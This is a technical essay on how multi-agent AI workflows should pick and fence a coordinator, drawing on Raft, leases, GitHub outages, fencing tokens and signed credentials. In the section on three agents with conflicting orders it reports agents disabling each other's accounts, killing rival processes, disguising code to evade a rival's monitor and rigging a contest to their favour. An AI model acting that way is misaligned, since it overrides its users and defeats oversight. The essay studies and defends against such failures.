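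It also assumes that members follow the rules whenever they are running. An agent that voted for C1, lost its record of that vote when its context was compacted, and then voted for C2 would violate this assumption without any bad intent, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Why an old leader carries on

Raft allows only one leader per epoch, but leaders of different epochs can be active at the same time. Suppose A leads epoch 7 when a network fault cuts A and B off from C, D and E. Those three stop receiving A's heartbeats and elect C as leader of epoch 8. A continues to act as leader because it still receives B's replies and no message about the election can reach it.

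Within Raft, this does little harm. A new log entry takes effect only after a majority has stored it, and A can reach only one other member. Once the network recovers, A receives a message from epoch 8 and steps down, and entries from C's log replace any that A failed to complete. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed this protection so that it doesn't depend on timing. A slow network or a faulty clock can leave the group without a working leader, but it can't make conflicting entries from two leaders both take effect.

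That protection covers only the log. If A also had permission to send emails or deploy code, it could do so without the other members' approval. A coordinating agent does most of its work through such actions. C1 could start a deployment after C2 had replaced it, unless the deployment system used fencing tokens to reject requests from an old epoch.

### Leases and clocks

A lease limits how long an old leader can keep acting as leader. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for copies of files. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file and can reuse its own copy during that time without checking with the server. Anyone installing a new version must wait until every leaseholder agrees or the leases run out, so an unreachable workstation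 can delay the change by at most ten seconds.

Engineers also use leases to manage leadership. The leader has to renew its lease before it expires, and a replacement can't start until the lease has expired. The old leader must stop at that point, and it can detect the expiry without receiving a message, which is useful when the network has failed.

It does need a working clock. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long the holder can safely rely on a lease:

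*t*c = max(0, *t*s − (*m*prop + 2*m*proc) − *ε*)

Here *t*s is the length of the lease at the server, *m*prop is the time a message takes to travel, *m*proc is the time each end takes to process it, and *ε* is an allowance for clock differences. With a ten-second lease, 20 milliseconds of travel, 5 milliseconds of processing at each end and an allowance of 100 milliseconds, the holder should stop after 9.87 seconds.

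A clock error larger than the allowance can produce two leaders. If the old leader's clock runs 10% slow, it counts ten seconds only after about 11.1 seconds, so a replacement that starts on time would overlap with the old leader for more than a second. A fast clock on the server that grants leases has the same effect. The opposite errors only cause some extra renewals. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much less common than crashes or lost messages.

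A leader that checks its lease and then pauses can act after the lease has ended, even if all the clocks are perfect. Suppose C1's harness checks a ten-second lease with one second left and then calls the model. The model takes 40 seconds to produce its next tool call, a request to deploy, and by then the lease has been over for 39 seconds. Checking again just before sending the request would catch this case, but the lease could still end while the request was in transit.

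Model calls also make it hard to choose a lease length. If C1 had to renew a ten-second lease itself, it would lose its leadership in the middle of every long call. A ten-minute lease would avoid that but could leave the team without a coordinator for ten minutes after a crash. The harness could renew the lease in the background, but this would prove only that the harness was running. An agent repeating the same failed command all night would keep its leadership. A better design would have the harness renew the lease only while the agent is completing steps, with a limit on how long one step may take.

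### GitHub in December 2012

Another way to deal with an unresponsive leader is to cut its power. GitHub's *Recent Load Balancer Problems* describes how the code-hosting website's cluster software treated a server as dead because a management command had failed. The software switched the server off through a separate management card, confirmed that the power was off, and only then started the server's work elsewhere. Engineers call this method STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head". It sometimes shuts down a healthy server, but it works provided the power goes off in time.

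GitHub's *A Note on the Recent Outages* (2010) describes how heavy load stopped a file server from answering heartbeats, and its partner took over. The old server "was not killed quickly enough", and staff had to clean up a split-brain pair.

The same weakness caused a much bigger outage on 22 December 2012, which GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) calls one of the worst in the site's history. It began with a planned software update on the switches that connected GitHub's racks of servers. The control software on one switch stopped while its network links stayed up. The partner switch therefore had conflicting signs of whether its neighbour had failed, and fell back on a disruptive takeover that blocked traffic between racks for about a minute and a half.

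GitHub kept its files on pairs of servers in different racks, with one server active and the other on standby. When the traffic stopped, many of these servers lost contact with their partners, sent commands to switch their partners off and tried to take over. The broken network failed to deliver some of the commands. When the network recovered, both servers in some pairs were trying to be active, and they shut each other down.

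Restarting the servers was slow because the two in a pair could hold different data. The server that had been active before the fault had the latest files, so starting the other one first could have brought back old data. Staff used central logs to identify the active server. Where those were inconclusive, they started one server without its file service and read its local logs. GitHub kept the site in maintenance mode until staff had recovered every pair, which took more than five hours.

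### GitHub in October 2018

By 2018 GitHub was using majority elections, but an outage that year still left it with two conflicting sets of data. According to GitHub's analysis, the outage began on 21 October, when routine work to replace failing network equipment cut the main data centre on the US East Coast off from the rest of the network for 43 seconds.

GitHub chose its main databases with a program called Orchestrator, which used Raft to agree on changes. The copies of Orchestrator outside the cut-off data centre formed a majority, as Raft is designed to work, and moved the leading role for several groups of databases to the West Coast. But just before the break, the East Coast databases had accepted some changes that they hadn't yet copied west. The West Coast databases then took new changes from users for nearly 40 minutes. Each side now had data that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't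 simply switch back.

Staff chose to protect the data even though it meant a longer outage. They restored the East Coast databases from backups, applied the changes made in the west, and then moved the leading role back. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break that started it. Afterwards, staff still had to reconcile the changes stranded in the east, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. GitHub changed Orchestrator's settings to stop it moving the leading role between regions.

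The election worked in this case, but the transfer of work from the old leader to the new one failed. Raft's own log avoids this problem because members refuse to vote for a candidate that lacks completed entries. GitHub's databases, however, copied their changes separately and with a delay.

Agent workflows have the same gap. If C1 accepts W1's code and then disappears before recording the decision, C2 may give the same work to W2, even if C2 was correctly chosen to replace C1. C2 should start from a stored task list and the shared code, and C1 should record each decision there before acting on it.

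### AgentsNet

These systems all run elections with ordinary programs. A team of agents could instead discuss who should lead. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this.

Each network had 4, 8 or 16 agents, and each agent could message only its neighbours. The agents exchanged messages for 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. This gave information time to cross the whole network and come back. The software then asked every agent whether it was the leader. A run counted as solved only if exactly one agent answered yes.

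| Model | Elections solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% |
| o4-mini | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% |

Among the lowest scorers, Llama 4 Scout did about as well as random guessing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse. If each of *n* agents ignored its messages and answered yes at random with probability 1/*n*, exactly one would answer yes with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is 42% for 4 agents and 38% for 16. A short program would solve every case by having each agent pass on the alphabetically first name it had seen so far. After *D* rounds, all the agents would be passing on the same name.

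Grötschla and colleagues found that performance generally fell as networks grew. The only model they tested on networks of 20 to 100 agents was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved almost nothing in any of the benchmark's five tasks at 100 agents. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the best had little trouble with small groups, so current models would probably do better.

The test is also easier than a real election. No agent crashes and every message arrives on time, so no agent has to guess whether a silent leader has crashed. The score also doesn't check whether the agents that answered "no" agree on who the leader is. In the database example, C1 could be the only agent claiming to lead while W2 took orders from W3.

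In the transcripts, agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, which probably caused some of the failures. In a related task, four agents had to choose a group of coordinators, and three had agreed on a correct plan. In the last round, an agent called Jeremy wrongly told the others that they were connected only through Jeremy, who should therefore be the sole coordinator. Two of them changed their answers to match, and the group failed.

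Agents running on the same model may also struggle to settle on different roles, because they tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a code branch with the same name. Raft uses random timeouts to break this kind of tie, but near-identical agents in conversation have no equally dependable way to break it.

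### Newer tests of agreement

More recent studies mostly test agreement in general, which includes choosing a leader. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which agents had to agree on a number and had no reason to prefer one over another. The agents often failed even when all of them were honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, not agreement on a bad value. Agents that elect a leader by conversation might therefore be more likely to end up with no leader than with two, although a worker might also start giving orders in a stalled team.

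*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) compares agents' performance with what is possible in classical theory. If *B* members may lie or behave arbitrarily, a group of at least 3*B* + 1 can still reach agreement with a suitable algorithm. Prompted agents failed to agree even when the number of such members was well within that limit. They didn't reliably carry out suitable algorithms from a prompt.

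A majority of agents may not last, either. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which three agents answered a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, the majority answer changed to 13. Changing one's mind is useful when the question has a right answer, but in an election it means a leader could lose its majority while already giving orders. Classical methods therefore make the majority's choice permanent.

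The shape of the network also affects whether agents agree. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups usually agreed by round 30 or stayed stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models tested, never reached agreement without messages when the network consisted of tight clusters with few links between them, much like a workflow with several subteams.

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of letting agents decide. When agents wanted the same goal, each used a language model to decide who should have it. The study compared this with a fixed rule that favoured the lowest-numbered agent. With five of the seven models, agents agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, and with Gemma 4 12B they agreed on 99%. Teams also finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under the fixed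 rule. But the software still drew at random when agents couldn't agree, and the two Llama models did worse than a simple program that used no language model.

### What an election costs

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort agents put into choosing a leader. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, built from several open-weight models, had to elect one representative to speak to humans for the group and pass on the humans' orders. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. An agent won with at least 75% of the votes, and the group failed if no agent had won after 20 rounds.

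No candidate was better than another, and agents could vote for themselves. The researchers varied only whether the agents could see labels showing which model family each agent belonged to.

| Agents | Elected a leader, no labels | Elected a leader, true labels | Average rounds | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 without, 9.8 with | 91,000 without, 161,000 with |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 without, 10.5 with | 114,000 without, 208,000 with |
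| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 without, 10.9 with | 216,000 without, 403,000 with |

When labels were visible, agents were more likely to adopt the votes of others with the same label, and the group split into blocs. The blocs followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them so that every agent had the wrong family name, and blocs also formed around meaningless colour names. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the labels rather than from any real similarity between the models.

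Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding such labels from the agents while the harness keeps them for its own use. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that hiding labels mostly reduced misplaced trust in risky workers. The agents would still need to know each other's roles, and the study didn't test labels such as "coordinator" and "worker".

A more basic problem is that, even without labels, nine agents needed about seven rounds and 91,000 tokens to make a choice where any answer would do. A Raft group makes the same kind of choice in well under a second without using a model. The researchers' software counted the votes and declared the winner. Two agents can't both have 75% of the votes, so this design ruled out two leaders whatever the agents said to each other.

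### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic's August 2026 report also describes an experiment on what agents do when several have a valid claim to the same system. The researchers started three copies of one model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine, and told each copy to rewrite the same Python backend, on a fourth machine, in a different language. They didn't tell the agents about each other. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

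Agents on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference and sabotaged the agents that made them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing processes. Some disguised their code as another agent's. An agent on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust backend report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

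Anthropic sorted the runs that settled into three kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to stop or to resolve the matter some other way. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs, an agent won by force, then undid its actions before agreeing to a truce. The terms weren't always neutral. In several runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages. One Rust agent proposed the contest partly because Rust was likely to win, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing measures that suited it. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' requests.

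This looks a lot like split-brain. Each agent had the access it needed, acted on instructions that seemed valid, and undid work it took for interference. The file servers that shut each other down in 2012 did much the same.

In split-brain, though, a fault produces a second leader alongside the proper one, and an epoch number can settle which is current. Anthropic's agents had no current or outdated leader, because their orders conflicted from the start, and none of them was confused about its own role. An election would have picked one of the three languages, but not necessarily the one the backend's owner wanted. Only a person with authority over all three orders could decide that, and in many of the truces the agents did ask for a human to step in.

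For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about how often agents would fight after an ordinary failover, when C1 and C2 would normally have the same goal. They might duplicate work or merge incompatible changes, but C1 would have much less reason to lock C2 out.

### Leaving the choice to software

Agents should not elect their coordinator by talking, at least when the coordinator can do something as serious as deploy code. The best models can usually manage it in small groups under good conditions, but an election matters most after a crash or a network fault, and the studies of agents didn't test those conditions. Ordinary software costs far less to run, can enforce one vote per member, and can store the result so that it's still available after every agent has compacted its context.

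Most workflows don't need their agents to elect a leader. The harness can name the coordinator when the job starts, as Claude Code does by keeping the main session as lead. That may be enough for a short job with a person nearby. The person can restart the coordinator if it crashes, because twenty idle minutes do less harm than two coordinators would.

A longer job that has to survive crashes needs a stored record of who leads. For the database migration, the record could be "coordinator: C1; epoch 7; lease ends at 14:05". If C1 fails to renew, the harness waits until the lease and a safety margin have passed, changes the record to C2 and epoch 8, and tells the workers. One machine can hold this record, but no new coordinator can take over while that machine is down. A company that can't accept that delay can keep the record on three or five servers that run Raft. The servers vote among themselves,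 without W1, W2 or W3.

The agents' opinions can still be useful. If C1 disappears, W2 may know the remaining work best, and a fixed rule such as "promote the lowest-numbered worker" would ignore this. W2 could say so in its reports, which the harness or a separate agent could use to choose a successor.

Collecting the facts in one place is probably better than asking the workers to vote. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among the agents. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

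Some jobs don't need a leader. Jo and Park (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that a bad leader can waste a whole round of slow model calls before the group replaces it. In their system, several workers answer the same question and other agents score every answer. A fixed formula then combines the scores so that a dishonest minority can't easily distort the result. This suits questions with several possible answers, but it wouldn't help much with the migration, where one party has to start the deployment exactly once.

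However the harness chooses C2, C1 may still be waiting for its model to respond when the record changes. C1's next tool call could be the deployment it planned in epoch 7.

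## Fencing tokens: refusing orders from a replaced coordinator

C1's late deployment request would look normal to the deployment service. C1 was the coordinator when its model call began, and nothing in the request shows that C2 has taken over since. The service can refuse the request only if it includes something that indicates its age.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the standard solution and describes a similar problem among programs that share a file. One program takes a lock with a time limit and pauses until after the lock has expired. A second program takes the lock and changes the file, then the first resumes and overwrites those changes. The database HBase once had this bug.

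Kleppmann's fix is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants the lock. A client sends its token with every write. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and pauses. Client 2 then gets token 34 and writes to the file. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage server rejects it because the server has already processed a write with token 34.

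For any resource, such as a file store or a code repository, the rule is:

```
highest = 0                     # kept on disk

on request (token, action):
    if token < highest:
        refuse
    otherwise:
        highest = token
        carry out action
```

A request whose token equals the highest number passes, because one leader sends many requests with the same token. The resource must compare the tokens and act on the request in a single step. Otherwise C1's request could pass the comparison, wait while C2 merges, and then take effect. The resource must also not lose its record of the highest number. A proposal for Apache Kafka, a system that carries streams of messages between programs, describes a replaced process that may be able to write again after Kafka loses its record of that process.

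The resource doesn't need an accurate clock, and it doesn't need to know whether C1 is still running.

### Chubby's sequencers

Google was using this method ten years before Kleppmann's article. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the service that Google's programs used to elect leaders. With each write to an existing file server, a new leader sent an extra integer, the number of times the lock had been acquired. The server needed one extra if-statement to reject writes with a lower number.

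Chubby also offered a fuller version called a sequencer, a short string containing the lock's name, whether the holder has exclusive or shared use, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. A server can check a sequencer against its copy of Chubby's data, which Chubby keeps up to date. A server that doesn't stay in contact with Chubby can instead compare it with the most recent sequencer it has seen. This second check is simpler, but it can't detect a change of leader until the new leader contacts the server.

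### Epoch 7 and epoch 8

In the database example, the epoch serves as the fencing token. C1 holds epoch 7 with a lease that ends at 14:05.

| Time | Event | Highest number at the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | C1's harness calls the model | 7 |
| 14:05 | The lease ends while the model is still working | 7 |
| 14:06 | After a safety margin, the harness makes C2 coordinator in epoch 8 | 7 |
| 14:09 | C2 merges W1's finished code with a request numbered 8 | 8 |
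| 14:12 | C1's model returns a request to merge an earlier version of that code, and the harness sends it with the number 7 | 8 |

The repository refuses C1's request because 7 is less than 8. Without the check, it might have put outdated code into the shared version.

Delays like this are normal for agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system in which agents share documents and lose ownership of them after a time limit. It reports that a limit set too tightly could expire while the model was still generating, and the system would then revert a valid write. Fencing protects the repository but doesn't prevent this kind of loss, so C1's nine minutes of work may still be wasted.

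### When the old request arrives first

Now suppose C1's model returns at 14:07. C2 is already coordinator, but it hasn't sent the repository anything. The highest number the repository has received is still 7, so it accepts C1's merge. If C2 read the shared code at 14:06, it is now planning from an outdated version.

The gap can last much longer at a resource that C2 doesn't use straight away, because each resource records only the highest number it has received itself. If C2 first contacts the deployment service at 15:00, that service will accept deployments from C1 for 54 minutes after C2 took over, even though the repository has been refusing C1 since 14:09.

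Kleppmann recommends using the token on every access to the resource. If this includes reads, C2's first look at the code would raise the repository's number to 8. But it still wouldn't protect the deployment service, so a new coordinator should register with every resource before it does anything else:

1. The harness records C2 as coordinator in epoch 8.
2. It sends the number 8 to the repository and the deployment service. Each raises its highest number to 8 and confirms, without changing anything else.
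3. C2 reads the task list, the shared code and the state of any deployment.
4. C2 starts giving orders.

If C2 did step 3 before step 2, C1 could still change the code after C2 had read it.

Kafka works in much the same way. *KIP 98 Exactly Once Delivery and Transactional Messaging*, by Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues, describes the design for producers, the programs that write messages. A producer that uses transactions across restarts has a permanent name, and each new instance must register under that name before it writes. Registration raises the producer's epoch, which shuts out any "zombie", an older instance that is still running. Kafka completes or cancels any transaction the zombie left unfinished before it lets the new instance begin.

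C2 needs an equivalent of that cleanup, because registering epoch 8 can't stop an action that a resource accepted earlier. If C1 started a ten-minute deployment at 14:04, the deployment will still be running when C2 takes over. C2 has to find it and decide whether to let it finish or cancel it.

If the deployment service is unreachable during the takeover, C2 can start work with the repository but can't yet rule out a deployment by C1. The confirmation also has to come from the component that refuses the orders. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tests a similar fault in gateways that control agents' tool calls. The researchers let the system receive and store a notice withdrawing permission, then blocked the update to one of two enforcement programs. In a test with a live agent, some later calls still reached the tool server.

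An epoch can also change too rarely. According to Apache Kafka's *KIP 1228*, Kafka could not reliably distinguish a late instruction to end an old transaction from one meant for the current transaction. A newer protocol fixes this by raising the epoch more often. C1 could have the same problem if it cancelled one deployment and started another within epoch 7. A delayed copy of the cancellation might stop the second deployment, so each deployment also needs its own ID.

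### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann wrote the article to criticize Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database. A program using Redlock asks several independent Redis servers, usually five, for the same lock, and holds it if a majority grant it in time. Kleppmann objected that Redlock gives each holder a random value instead of a rising number, and that it relies too much on timing. For example, client 1 might hold the lock on servers A, B and C when C's clock jumps forward and the lock there expires early. Client 2 could then get the lock on C, D and E, and both clients would have a majority.

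Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He agreed that Redis should use a type of clock that can't jump. But he rejected another of Kleppmann's examples, in which a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way. Redlock has the client check the time again after it gets the lock, so this client would discover that the lock had expired.

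Sanfilippo seems to be right about that example. But a client can also pause after the second check, and Sanfilippo accepted that this affects every lock with a time limit. So their real disagreement is about whether fencing is a sensible remedy.

Sanfilippo's main objection was that people need locks most when they have no other control over the resource. He saw little reason to use a strong lock if the resource could refuse conflicting requests by itself. This is a good point, since fencing moves the final protection from the lock to the resource. But the resource still needs to know which request is current, and that ordering has to come from whatever grants leadership. Fencing also doesn't choose a leader, so without a lock or an election, C1 and C2 could keep taking higher numbers and shutting each other out.

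Sanfilippo also argued that fencing requires too much of the resource, which must be linearizable to refuse every old token. This means that each operation takes effect at a single moment, in an order consistent with real time. The requirement is real but fairly modest, since each resource only needs to store one number and compare it with the incoming token as part of its own action. Burrows described this as a single if-statement. A repository that processes merges one at a time already meets most of the requirement.

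If a store can do this, Sanfilippo continued, it can also issue rising numbers for Redlock. That works only if the numbers follow the order in which clients get the lock. C1 could get the lock and stall before collecting its number. C2 could then get the lock and collect 8, after which C1 wakes and collects 9, leaving the replaced coordinator with the higher number. C1 could catch this by checking its lock again after collecting the number, but the result would depend on the clocks.

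Sanfilippo also suggested using Redlock's random values as tokens. A client writes its value to the resource before starting work, and the resource accepts the client's later change only if that value is still there. Suppose C1 writes "a4" and C2 later replaces it with "f9". The resource then rejects C1's merge because "a4" is gone, just as it would reject a request numbered 7.

The method fails if C1 stalls before registering. C2 registers "f9", then C1 wakes and replaces it with "a4". Nothing about "a4" shows that it is older, so the repository starts refusing C2 and accepting C1. If the tokens were numbered, the repository would have rejected C1's attempt to register 7 after 8.

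This may not matter for a shared file, because C1 would read the latest version before changing it and no update would be lost. It matters a good deal for leadership, because the repository would be accepting commands from the wrong coordinator. Random tokens can keep two coordinators from mixing their changes, but they can't show which coordinator is current.

Later advice has mostly moved towards Kleppmann's position. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a page on Sanfilippo's own site, recommends increasing tokens for critical applications and notes that random values provide no order. The Redlock documentation from Valkey, another database that supports the method, advises users to implement fencing tokens with any distributed lock, although Valkey marks the page as under review. Hazelcast sells a lock that issues fencing tokens. But Sanfilippo was right that many resources can't check a token, and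 this is a serious limit for agents because they use many kinds of outside tools.

### Adding the number to an agent's requests

Only some agent actions need fencing. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that keep data correct. Two workers reading the same file waste a few language-model tokens, but two coordinators merging or deploying can break the service, so merge and deploy requests should carry fencing tokens.

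The harness should attach the number, because a model might omit it, miscopy a digit or pick up an old value from its context. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that an agent's messages will match the expected format only roughly, and only most of the time.

The harness also has to attach the epoch number C1 received when it became coordinator. If it instead looked up the current epoch each time it sent a request, it would put an 8 on C1's late merge, and the repository would accept the merge. This mistake would be easy to make if one harness runs both coordinators.

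The resource should perform the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which worker A loses ownership of a job but is never told. Worker A is running normally, and only an epoch check at the target stops its outdated change. Worker B has the current epoch, but its change must still pass the usual validation. Likewise, C2's merges should still have to pass the tests.

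Some agent software issues fencing tokens but doesn't check them on every write. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a shared memory for agents that includes locks with fencing tokens, but ordinary writes to its storage skip the check, so an agent that has lost its lock can still write. The paper calls these locks advisory.

Many repositories and deployment tools have nowhere to put an epoch. A company can place a gateway in front of such a tool. The gateway is a program that receives the agents' requests, compares the epoch numbers, and passes on the requests it accepts. This works only if the gateway is the only route to the tool, because an agent with its own password for a repository, for example, could go around it.

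A gateway also adds a delay between accepting a request and delivering it, so it might accept C1's merge under epoch 7 and then register epoch 8 before the merge reaches the repository. To prevent this, the gateway should stop accepting requests under epoch 7, then wait to confirm epoch 8 until it knows the outcome of every earlier request. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) uses a similar procedure to retire old versions of tool definitions. Its gateway admits no new calls under the old version, but keeps that version open until all admitted and uncertain calls have cleared.

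C1 can also cause trouble without touching the repository, for example by giving W1 a new task after C2 has taken over. The harness could treat each worker's mailbox as another resource and refuse to deliver an assignment from an earlier epoch.

A refusal should include the reason. If C1 receives only "permission denied", it may try again or look for another way to merge. A better message would be "Epoch 7 has ended and C2 is now the coordinator. Do not retry." Kafka similarly returns a specific error to a replaced producer. But an agent may not follow an instruction in an error message, so the harness should also save C1's unfinished results, which C2 may be able to use, then change C1's recorded role and stop its session.

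### Emails and other actions that can't be fenced

Suppose the migration ends with an email telling customers that the new database is live. A mail server doesn't compare epochs, and nobody can take back an email once it has arrived. If C1 sends the message at 14:07, customers will read it before it is true, and they may get it again from C2 later. Payments have the same problem if the payment service ignores the epoch. So do the physical objects that Sanfilippo mentions, since a box can't check a robot's epoch.

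The company could send all email through a gateway that checks the epoch. This would stop most late messages, but not one that left just before C2 took over.

Chubby has a cruder protection for servers that can't check sequencers. If a lock holder fails or loses contact, Chubby makes other clients wait up to a minute before taking the lock. Burrows calls this imperfect, and it is even weaker for agents because a single model call can last longer than a minute.

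Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If the service receives the same key twice, it acts only once. C1 and C2 would have to use the same key, so the harness should build it from the task ("announce the migration"), not the agent's name. That would prevent the duplicate email, but not the premature one.

But tools that offer such keys may be rare. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied how agents cause duplicate actions. Agents used keys when a tool accepted them, but in the main set-up only two of the eleven write operations that were unsafe to repeat did. The paper suggests that many real services are worse.

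An agent without a key can look for signs that the action has already happened. But in the same study, a check that missed delayed actions was worse than no check, because agents trusted the result when they should have asked for help. If C2 finds no announcement in the sent folder, C1's email could still be on its way. When there is no limit on the delay, C2 can't rule this out by checking and should report the email's status to a person as uncertain.

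*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how the same uncertainty can break a spending limit. A coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one too, but the reply gets lost. The software assumes that A has crashed and returns its share to the budget, so B pays again. Then A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments when only two were allowed.

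In their system, A's share stays reserved until trustworthy evidence shows what happened or the system permanently writes the share off. The system uses epochs to refuse later requests from a replaced holder, but never as proof that an earlier action failed. Likewise, the harness should not treat the move to epoch 8 as evidence of what C1 did in epoch 7.

### Tests with agents

Several research systems for agents now use epochs or similar numbers, though their tests cover different things. Zhu and Wang used a computer to explore a formal model of their protocol, and they also crashed two programs that shared a database. The spending limit held in every case they tried, but none of the tests involved a language model.

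*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) cancels every lease when the epoch changes. A process that then asks for permission under its old lease gets a "stale-epoch" refusal until it renews the lease. *Atomix* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and retries a failed one under a new epoch. Its experiments injected faults into tool calls but assumed a single process in charge, so they didn't cover two coordinators on different machines.

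The failover test in *S-Bus* (2026) is closer to the database example. One agent reads shared data, and the testers then kill the server that leads the group. A second agent changes the data through the new leader. When the first agent tries to save its outdated version, the new leader should refuse it. But the leader is an ordinary server, and the number it checks is the version of the data, not the epoch of a coordinating agent.

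*Resume Means Resume* (2026) uses a live model to show what can happen when nothing refuses an outdated action. An agent paused for approval, received it, and ran a tool once. The testers then resumed the same workflow with an edited decision, but the agent repeated its first answer and the tool ran a second time with the old value.

Nobody appears to have published a test that stalls a coordinating agent during a model call, appoints a replacement and then sends the old agent's request. Comparing token 7 with token 8 is ordinary code, and there is little reason to doubt that it would work. The more useful findings would be how often a refused coordinator stops, retries or finds another route, and whether common harnesses attach the right token.

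### Why W3 could still get through

A fencing token shows when a request's authority began but doesn't identify its sender. After the takeover, a shared task file might contain the line "coordinator: C2; epoch 8". If models wrote the epoch number themselves, W3 could copy the 8 into a merge request and the repository would accept it. W3 could do this without any bad intent, because its context already reads like a coordinator's notes and 8 is the obvious value to enter.

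A wrong guess could be worse, because if W3 wrote 9, the repository would store 9 as its highest number and start refusing C2's requests. Each resource should therefore register a new epoch number only when it comes from the service that appoints coordinators, and reject any other request with an unregistered number.

Having the harness attach the epoch number helps, because W3's session has none. But W3 can also run shell commands, so if it can reach the repository directly, it can send its own request with the copied number.

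Besides using numbers, Chubby checked each client's permissions when the client opened a file, and it added check digits to the file's handle so that clients couldn't invent one. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* pairs the epoch with a list of permitted machines and a cryptographic key for each. The repository likewise needs proof that a request numbered 8 came from C2, which a signed credential can provide.

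## Credentials that tie authority to a verified role

Since W3 could copy the current epoch number, the repository also has to check which agent is making the request and what role it holds. Whatever assigns the roles has to supply that information in a form that W3 can't alter or pass off as its own.

Suppose the service that appoints coordinators also issues a signed credential to every agent. After C2's takeover, two of them might look like this:

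| Field | C2's credential | W3's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | C2 | W3 |
| Role | coordinator | worker |
| Workflow | database migration | database migration |
| Epoch | 8 | 8 |
| Permitted actions | assign tasks, merge, deploy | edit and test the third service |
| Expiry | 14:20 | 14:20 |
| Agent's public key | C2's | W3's |
| Signature | the issuer's | the issuer's |

The issuer computes the signature from all the other fields, using a private key that no agent can read. The repository has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If W3 changes "worker" to "coordinator" in its own credential, the signature no longer matches the text.

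The credential deliberately includes both the role and the permitted actions, even though they overlap. The repository authorizes requests using the list of actions, so it doesn't need a definition of "coordinator". The issuer uses the role to determine which actions to list, and people use it when they read the logs. The workflow field prevents the coordinator of another job from merging changes in this one.

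### What the repository checks

When a merge request arrives, the repository asks five questions and refuses at the first "no":

1. Does the issuer's signature match the credential?
2. Does the sender hold the private key that goes with the public key in the credential?
3. Is the credential still in date?
4. Is it for this workflow, and is its epoch current?
5. Do its permitted actions include merging?

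W3's own credential passes the first four checks while it is in date, but fails the fifth because it doesn't list merging. The first check stops an edited credential, as well as a request that has only the copied 8 and no credential. The second stops W3 if it copies C2's credential out of a log. C1's late merge fails the third or fourth check.

None of this depends on W3 identifying its role correctly. W3 can't merge even if its context still reads like a coordinator's notes and it keeps trying to assign work.

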